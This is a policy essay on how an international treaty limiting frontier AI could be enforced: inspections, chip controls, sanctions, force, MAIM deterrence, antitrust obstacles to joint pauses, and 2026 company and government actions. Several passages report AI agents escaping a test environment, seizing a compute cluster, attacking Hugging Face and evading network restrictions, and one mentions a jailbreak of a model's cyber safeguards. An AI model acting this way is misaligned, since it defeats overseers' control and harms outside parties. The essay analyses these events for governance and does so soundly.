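A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they think the law requires it. It then binds even countries that never signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that this can happen quickly, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states the rule affects most. For AI, those states are the United States and China, and neither has accepted a limit yet. Even if both did, a state that consistently objected while the rule was forming would be exempt, so customary law would do little to constrain a determined holdout.

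An older customary rule might help a little. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government could argue that hosting an uncontrollable AI project breaks this rule. But it would have to prove the danger, which experts dispute, and the court can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction.

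An article on the legal website Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies, and that the court has applied the ban on force whatever the weapon. On the same site, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). These positions are compatible, because existing law already covers an attack on a data centre or harm that spreads across a border, but it contains no compute threshold and gives inspectors no right to enter a building.

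### Conditions on trade

Parties can refuse to sell chips to a country without its consent, because the treaty binds the sellers. Under the MIRI draft, parties would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, a technology from around 2011. That would include the processors in phones and many other ordinary products. Scher and colleagues add that the parties could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models online.

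World Trade Organization rules forbid most export bans between members, but they make an exception for essential security interests. A panel ruled in 2019 that judges may review how a government uses this exception. But the organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing. A country outside the agreement would therefore be unlikely to obtain chips by suing.

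A ban on selling chip-making machines is easier to enforce than a ban on selling chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that one of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. They also suggest controlling refined rare earths, which only a few countries supply.

Governments can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell in their countries. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies tested models before release and accepted independent audits. This could influence a company whose own government refuses to regulate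 it, but not a secret state project with no customers.

A single government can cut off access to AI quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Such a step would hurt a country that rents its AI from American companies, but not one that runs its own models on its own chips.

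### Entering a suspected site within 24 hours

The MIRI draft gives the parties stronger powers over one another. Any party with credible information can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. If the Executive Council approves, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host and the requesting party must approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

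Staff could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed in 24 hours, but they could erase logs or send model weights elsewhere over a network. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could also finish most of a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP run in that time, although this is less alarming because the limit has a wide safety margin.

The procedure's weakness is that the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it. Adopting that default for AI would make it much harder for a powerful state to block an inspection. As the draft stands, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on the permanent inspectors in each other's declared data centres and on their own intelligence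 agencies.

Countries outside the agreement have no duty to admit inspectors. The Council can ask them for information, but if they refuse, the evidence has to come from satellites, defectors, chip records or spies. Such evidence can be badly wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons that did not exist.

Better records would reduce that risk for countries inside the agreement. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Other governments can examine the evidence for themselves when there is a gap in audited records, whereas an intelligence agency may refuse to explain how it knows something.

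### From sanctions to the destruction of hardware

When one party suspects another of cheating, the draft's normal procedure begins with a complaint, which the accused government must answer within five days. If the Council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

The draft's term "protective actions" covers sabotage and force, including cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware. Except in emergencies, governments must try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before taking them. The same rules apply to parties and non-parties.

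| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips and machines | Supplier governments in the coalition | None beyond the country's refusal to join | Immediate for new sales, years for existing chips to wear out |
| Challenge inspection (parties only) | Executive Council, by consensus | Credible information | Access within 24 hours of approval |
| Sanctions | Each government, or the Security Council | A finding of a violation, or a government's own judgement | Days to impose, often years to have an effect |
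| Cyberattack | Any party | Credible evidence of a forbidden project | Hours to carry out, but possibly years to prepare |
| Seizing or destroying hardware | Any party | Credible evidence of a forbidden project | Days or weeks, if the site's location is known |

The draft therefore requires the most agreement for an inspection and the least for an attack. A single party may attack another country based on its own judgment of the evidence. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

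The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an attacker would only have to show that the training was taking place. This makes the red line clear, but it could permit an attack on a project that was far from dangerous.

Under the draft, an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit civilian harm where practical. The attacker must also publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government. The other parties promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but the United States would be unlikely to keep this promise if China bombed a data centre in Texas.

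Scher and colleagues defend stating in the treaty when force is acceptable. They think the threat of force is central to the agreement, and that governments are less likely to miscalculate or misuse force if the conditions are explicit. They also want force available against leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

### Small states, middle powers and nuclear-armed states

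Refusing to supply chips would be enough against most small states. A country with no chip industry might still exceed the draft's limit with the chips it already had, but it would have trouble replacing any it lost. If sanctions failed, one successful cyberattack or air strike could end its programme. The hardest part would be finding the chips if the government had spread them among ordinary buildings.

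A middle power could hold out longer. It might own several large data centres, have powerful allies, or supply something the coalition needs. South Korea, for example, could answer sanctions with an embargo on high-bandwidth memory. Other countries would suffer from sanctions but might endure them for years, especially if they thought superintelligence would make them rich. An attack would probably delay the project, but it would also risk a regional war and might persuade the government to hide its next one. The coalition would have to be prepared to strike again.

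Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Seven of them have no industry that makes leading AI chips, so refusing to sell them chips could work where an attack would be too dangerous. Russia could veto Security Council sanctions, but other countries could still refuse to sell it chips.

The United States and China are different because both can replace much of what an attack destroys. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output implies that China could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents in about six weeks, or in about five months if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. Bombing a Chinese data centre would therefore cause only a short delay unless the attacker also destroyed the chip factories, which would be a much larger act of war.

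The choice to attack also depends on how likely the project is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Suppose a government considers the two equally bad. Let *p* be the chance that the project ends in catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, and *q* the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If these chances are small, attacking reduces the total risk only when

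*s* × *p* > *q*.

If *p* is 10% and an attack would work half the time, the risk of nuclear war must be below 5%. If *p* is 1%, it must be below 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why governments that disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about using force. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone may accept a substantial risk of war to stop it. The government it attacks would believe its own project was safe and see the attack as aggression.

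Sanctions and force could therefore impose the limits on most countries that refuse them, but not on the two founding members of MIRI's coalition. The main deterrent for each of those two would have to be the prospect that the other would resume the race or sabotage its projects.

### Leaving the agreement

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party alone makes that judgement, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires only 90 days' notice, while the draft requires twelve months, during which inspections continue.

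During that year, the departing state must transfer its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making machines to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no earlier treaty that goes this far. After leaving, the state can face the same protective actions as any other outsider.

These terms would suit a government that no longer wanted to pay for inspections but had no plans for a frontier project. A government that was leaving to build one would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Its refusal would still give the others up to a year's warning before it was legally free to resume development. A government that wanted to avoid giving that warning would stay in the agreement and cheat.

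These terms would be even harder to apply to the United States. It has about 12 million H100-equivalents of compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the American share and Stanford's estimate of the world total. No other country could force the US government to ship that many chips abroad or destroy them.

Scher and colleagues mention some stronger options that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's large clusters.
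- New chips could stop working unless several parties regularly renewed their licences.
- The parties could keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

Expiring licences would let the other parties stop a departing state's chips without sanctions or bombs. But each government would give its rivals the power to shut down AI services that its hospitals, companies and perhaps its armed forces relied on. The chips would also have to resist tampering by a state, and the MIRI team thinks developing that security could take another two to five years. Older chips without licence locks would keep working.

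### Would force be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51, on the grounds that superintelligence would arise so fast, and threaten so many people, that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive.

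Most international lawyers would probably reject this claim. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the government responsible may not intend to harm anyone. Many governments accept a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept a right to act against a danger that may develop later. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let states use force to protect wider security interests.

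The best reply is that a country might have no later chance to defend itself. Some lawyers judge whether an attack is imminent partly by asking whether the victim will have another chance to prevent it. If a superintelligence could escape control within days of being completed, the last chance to stop it might come while it was still in training. But the attacker would have to show that this project would produce such a system, something even its developers could not predict.

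The treaty could not remove the problem by declaring protective actions lawful, because under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty. Only parties to the treaty would have agreed to the declaration anyway. There is some precedent for such consent in advance. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But an assembly of all the members makes that decision, whereas the MIRI draft leaves it to a single government.

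Lesser measures raise fewer difficulties. A government can lawfully seize smuggled chips in its own ports, but stopping a foreign ship on the high seas normally requires the consent of the country whose flag it flies. Many lawyers would treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it destroyed equipment as a bomb would, but they disagree about operations that only delete files or corrupt a training run.

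MIRI's staff say in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. The safest legal remedy would be a Security Council resolution, passed in advance, that identified unauthorised frontier training as a threat to peace and authorised specific responses. This would give a firm legal basis for enforcing the limits against small and middle powers. The permanent members could still use their vetoes to protect themselves, which makes them unlikely to be punished but more likely to agree.

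### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage might also limit AI without any treaty. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a deterrence theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a superpower would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it, because an uncontrolled system might kill everyone and a controlled one could let the rival dominate. Each superpower would therefore disable any rival project that came too close to superintelligence, and knowing this, each would hold back.

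The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Under MAIM the threatened loss is much smaller, since an attacker might destroy a project rather than a country. A government could therefore carry out the threat more easily, but its rival would have less reason to fear it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a standoff of this kind as a possible default outcome. Sabotage might start with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model, and escalate to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and sabotage it. Allied saboteurs sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks to sabotage Iran's.

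MAIM and the protective actions in the MIRI draft use similar threats, but the draft adds numerical limits, inspections and a complaints procedure. Without these, governments would have to guess what their rivals would tolerate. A new data centre might be for forbidden training or for ordinary customers. AI research is gradual, so there may be no single event, like a nuclear test, that shows a rival has gone too far. Governments could announce their own red lines, but a rival could then work just short of them without provoking a response.

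A state could also make its chips harder to target by putting them underground or dividing them among many sites, each too small to show up reliably in satellite images. An attacker could cut off an underground data centre's electricity and cooling, but bombing a power station might also black out a city. Copied model weights could survive any of these attacks. MAIM therefore works best against a large project in its early stages, before the developer has a finished model to copy.

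*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can restrain the main powers without escalation only if their leaders already accept its premises, and some may not. A leader who regards a frontier project as ordinary business will see an attack on it as unprovoked, and may respond with nuclear weapons. The paper counts escalation as a real disadvantage of deterrence, but adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war. It expects deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and methods will make dangerous projects easier to build.

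The legal objection applies even if nobody carries out the threat. According to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A government that publicly promised to bomb a rival's data centres could therefore breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

A 2026 variant, multi-sovereign MAIM, would combine deterrence with an international organisation that holds most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites and cuts off anyone who breaks the limits. Each member country would also have ways to stop dangerous work, starting with collective off-switches and extending, in extreme cases, to acting alone. Countries such as France and Britain could announce in advance what would make them intervene but leave the exact threshold ambiguous.

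Letting any one of several governments order a shutdown alone would prevent the United States and China from excusing each other, and it would give smaller countries a reason to take part. But it would also raise the chance of a mistaken or malicious shutdown. If ten governments could each act alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be almost 10% a year. If any two had to agree, and their errors were independent, it would fall to about 0.4%, though getting a second government to agree would take time. Ambiguous thresholds would help discourage work just below the line, but also make it easier for a country to cross one by accident.

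## Can AI companies make the agreement work, or must governments?

Sanctions, inspections and threats of sabotage put pressure on governments, but private companies do most of the world's frontier training. A treaty binds states, each state binds its companies through national law, and each company has to control its staff and its AI systems. Companies can also restrain themselves before a treaty or law requires it, and in 2026 several tried.

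### How a treaty reaches a training run

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and even then it may not bind a company. The Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that American courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless its terms apply directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. The MIRI draft would have each party set up or empower an agency to enforce the rules, so Congress would probably have to legislate. Until it did, the president could lack clear power to fine a company for a training run that the treaty prohibits.

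A national law can also be too vague to work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the unclear scope of the duty may be partly to blame. A treaty that required states to make companies report "incidents" without defining the term would have the same problem in every country.

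An agreement also depends on companies controlling their own systems. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A company can therefore break a rule without anyone there deciding to, and it cannot report to a government what it has not noticed.

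### What the companies promised

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could make the change by itself because it had not made the promise to any particular party.

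In June the company replaced the pledge with a conditional offer, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could check. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the company's reasoning that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead, and the world would gain no process for deciding what to do next. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, also recalls the 2023 open letter that asked every developer to stop for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would.

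Five days after making the offer, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) takes this as a sign that leading firms won't slow down voluntarily in a competitive market. It also notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before the offer. The release did not break Anthropic's word, because nobody had met the offer's condition. But a conditional offer like this has no effect until somebody organises the other companies.

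In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, but did not say when it should be used. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, complained that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies. It suggested setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging companies that pass them to move people and chips to safety work or to new uses of existing models. The institute adds that AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today. The policy would therefore satisfy some people who want pacing, but nobody who wants a halt.

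The September plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) has three steps, but Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first, which gives independent evaluators much the same access as employees and lets them report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would also agree on limits on the rate of progress, but he wrote that some of the most useful coordination of this kind was legally difficult and would need the government's support.

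The replies went no further than the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not say what he would do. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release prevents some misuse, but the developer can still use the model privately to build the next one.

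### Stopping alone

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the months after the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

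OpenAI's rivals had no duty to pause when it did. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, during OpenAI's first pause, and Google announced a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. These releases do not prove that either company kept training throughout OpenAI's pauses, because developers finish training a model before they announce it. Anthropic had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. But OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped for their own reasons and decided for themselves when to start again.

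Anthropic then went further. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law and reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company. Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), pretraining moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will wait longer if its security and safety work is not good enough by then. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they will make up part of the lost time.

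Six weeks is about a quarter of the leading country's six-month lead in Gan's model. A company or country that is ahead can accept one such delay, and perhaps two or three, before it has to consider what its rivals are doing. To keep delaying, it needs some assurance that they are waiting too.

The company is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day trial 26. The rule limits how often a model can help build its successor, but not how large each improvement is. A developer might also release a series of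 small improvements and claim that none was big enough to trigger the wait.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories state that they "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Their only firm promise is that they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices.

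In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) compares the Accord with the agreements his team used to negotiate. The committee can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security, and the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because with those words in it, nobody could ever show that a company had broken it. The Accord lacks the force of law or of an executive order. He finds it closer to the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which were more detailed. The Accord also doesn't change what the companies earn by pushing ahead.

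Outsiders can check whether the signatories meet the deadlines they accepted in December for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards. But a company that missed them would face embarrassment at most, and its auditors would be less independent than treaty inspectors because the company hires them and can dismiss them.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to pause

American competition law is an obstacle to anything firmer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

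Felstead shows how much depends on the design of the pause, using the example of *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI proposal by Alaga and Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models and publish no related research. They all resume only after someone has studied the problem and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set this up.

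| Version | What starts a pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Collective agreement | Developers promise one another to pause if any model fails | High, possibly illegal per se | Checks and penalties make it work, but also prove that an agreement exists |
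| Shared auditor | Each developer has a separate contract with one auditor, who triggers the pause | Lower, though one firm's failure still limits another's output | It reaches only the auditor's clients |
| Legal duty | A statute requires the tests and the pause | Largely gone | A legislature has to pass it |

The companies could argue that the pause protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with them. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation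 and damages of three times the loss. A promise from the White House would not remove this risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue anyway.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could clarify when a safety pause would get the more lenient test. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest answer. If the law orders every developer to stop when a model passes a set threshold, a company that stops is obeying the law rather than conspiring with anyone. An international agreement would have the same effect once Congress wrote it into law, so antitrust law is an obstacle to company pacts but hardly to a treaty.

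### What the US government did in June

Until June 2026, the US government had relied mostly on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that let developers submit their most advanced systems for security vetting for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory.

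Two days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort users by nationality, particularly where other companies had built the models into their own software, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

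The directive did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and fair process set out in a statute. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

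The episode is good evidence that a government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, with no new law. No voluntary pledge has come close to that. It is weaker evidence that a government could enforce a halt, because the order restricted who could use two finished models but did not tell Anthropic to stop training new ones or to delete the weights. The order also affected only one company, so the abilities that worried the government stayed available elsewhere. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, uses this point to argue that states can no longer stop AI's advance. That conclusion goes too far, because the government had not tried to restrain the other developers, and a law with a compute threshold would apply to all of them.

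A government can also press a company to loosen its own limits. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Defense Department asked it to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Fudan University says was historically meant for foreign competitors. Anthropic sued, saying the decision could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The same officials might one day enforce an AI treaty, so the treaty could not rely on their goodwill towards cautious companies.

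### Washington's and Beijing's hold over their developers

The US and Chinese governments can both put strong pressure on companies at home. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the US government can influence them through export controls, contracts and, if Congress agrees, legislation. It also has some influence over Chinese developers, because they want American chips. But companies in the United States can resist by suing, as Anthropic did, and by lobbying Congress not to act.

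Chinese developers have fewer ways to resist. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company in China must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators have also shown they can stop a very large private company at short notice. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, they blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company that was about to raise more than $34 billion.

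The Chinese AI rules of 2023 exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Much like the American order of June, they control what a developer may release but give regulators no way to prevent a large training run. Each government would therefore need new powers to carry out a cap or a halt, even though it can already badly harm its companies.

Beijing could probably give itself those powers sooner than Washington, whose main difficulty would be passing the law. China's leaders do not need the votes of an independent legislature, but they would have more trouble convincing other countries that they were using the powers. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies felt free to sign the July letter, and American companies have taken disputes with their government to open court. A rival can learn a lot from such letters and court cases. Staff and companies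 in China rarely challenge the government in public, so American officials would have to depend more on inspectors there.

### Where a government's control runs out

A government that regulates its companies may still exempt itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The MIRI draft covers governments too, because each state promises not to build superintelligence itself and to stop others from building it. But a state that wanted to cheat could move a forbidden project from a company into a military programme, where inspectors would have the most trouble monitoring it.

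Commercial and military AI already overlap. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put their AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover the use of AI and are not evidence of secret frontier training, but they put more of the companies' work out of public view. They also make the government a customer of the companies it would have to restrain. An official who could suspend a model with one letter may hesitate when the armed forces depend on it.

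Governments also depend on the companies for knowledge. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic raised almost a thousand times as much, $81.3 billion, when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News. A regulator on that budget could not repeat a frontier company's experiments, so it would have to rely largely on the company's own records and on reports from evaluators working inside the company. The institute argues that policymakers need better evidence about automated research than open letters and the companies' private studies, and it recommends laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

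A company might instead leave for a country with weaker rules. A frontier developer would struggle to do this, because most of its chips are in data centres that it cannot move quietly, and under the MIRI draft it could not take them to a country outside the agreement. A small group of researchers could leave much more easily and might need only rented chips. If one party to the agreement enforced the rules less strictly, developers would have a reason to move there, and the other parties would have a reason to relax their own enforcement to keep them. Common minimum rules would help if inspectors checked how each state applied them.

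Neither companies nor governments can shut down an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The June order worked because Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 private and let customers use the model only through its own service. If Anthropic had published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept running even after it closed the service. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme requires developers to restrict access to any released model that resembles a dangerous one. Developers cannot do this with an open model, so Alaga and Schuett concluded that participating developers should not publish frontier weights.

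A government could ban the publication of new frontier weights and order websites to take down old ones. That would slow their spread, but people who already had copies could keep them, share them and train them further. Under the MIRI draft, someone with fewer than sixteen H100s could spend a week retraining a published model without having to tell anyone. Each open release therefore permanently raises the level of AI that people can use despite an agreement. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so a ban on new releases would matter most if China joined it.

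### Should companies go first?

Supporters of company action say that only companies can act fast enough. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September asked all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with independent parties checking compliance. Its signatories wanted the companies to begin because AI was advancing so quickly, but they did not see this as a replacement for state, federal or international law.

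Amodei gives a second reason, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If one company adopts a good practice, it attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy it. Events in 2026 offer some support for this, since OpenAI promised within days to embed evaluators too, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Embedded evaluators also matter for an international agreement, because after a year inside a company they will know which records reveal a forbidden project and which are useless. Choussat and Khoja's plan for the parties to place inspectors in each other's laboratories needs that experience.

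But companies have copied the easier practices. Admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a training run, and Altman's promise in September did not include a delay like the one Anthropic later announced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy itself. He argues that a company has to stay near the front for others to follow its example, and that staying there pushes them to develop AI faster. He thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If so, spreading them is a poor reason to accept faster development.

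Others fear that promises will replace law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. The worry is reasonable, because a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to the Accord as proof that the industry is policing itself. Trump praised the Accord's "self-policing" when he signed it.

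There is little evidence, though, that the pledges of 2026 stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. Congress was slow to regulate AI before them, and Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei says that only a law can make all companies comply. His five principles would let regulators stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. No American authority used such a power in June, and a treaty that limited training would need regulators with that power in every country with a frontier developer.

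Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that suit them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using talk of danger to hold back cheaper open models, and other critics suspect that a pause would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Anthropic's recent stock market listing gives investors a stake in the outcome. These possible conflicts of interest are a reason for legislators to set the thresholds and for someone other than the companies to choose the auditors, though they don't show that the proposed rules are bad.

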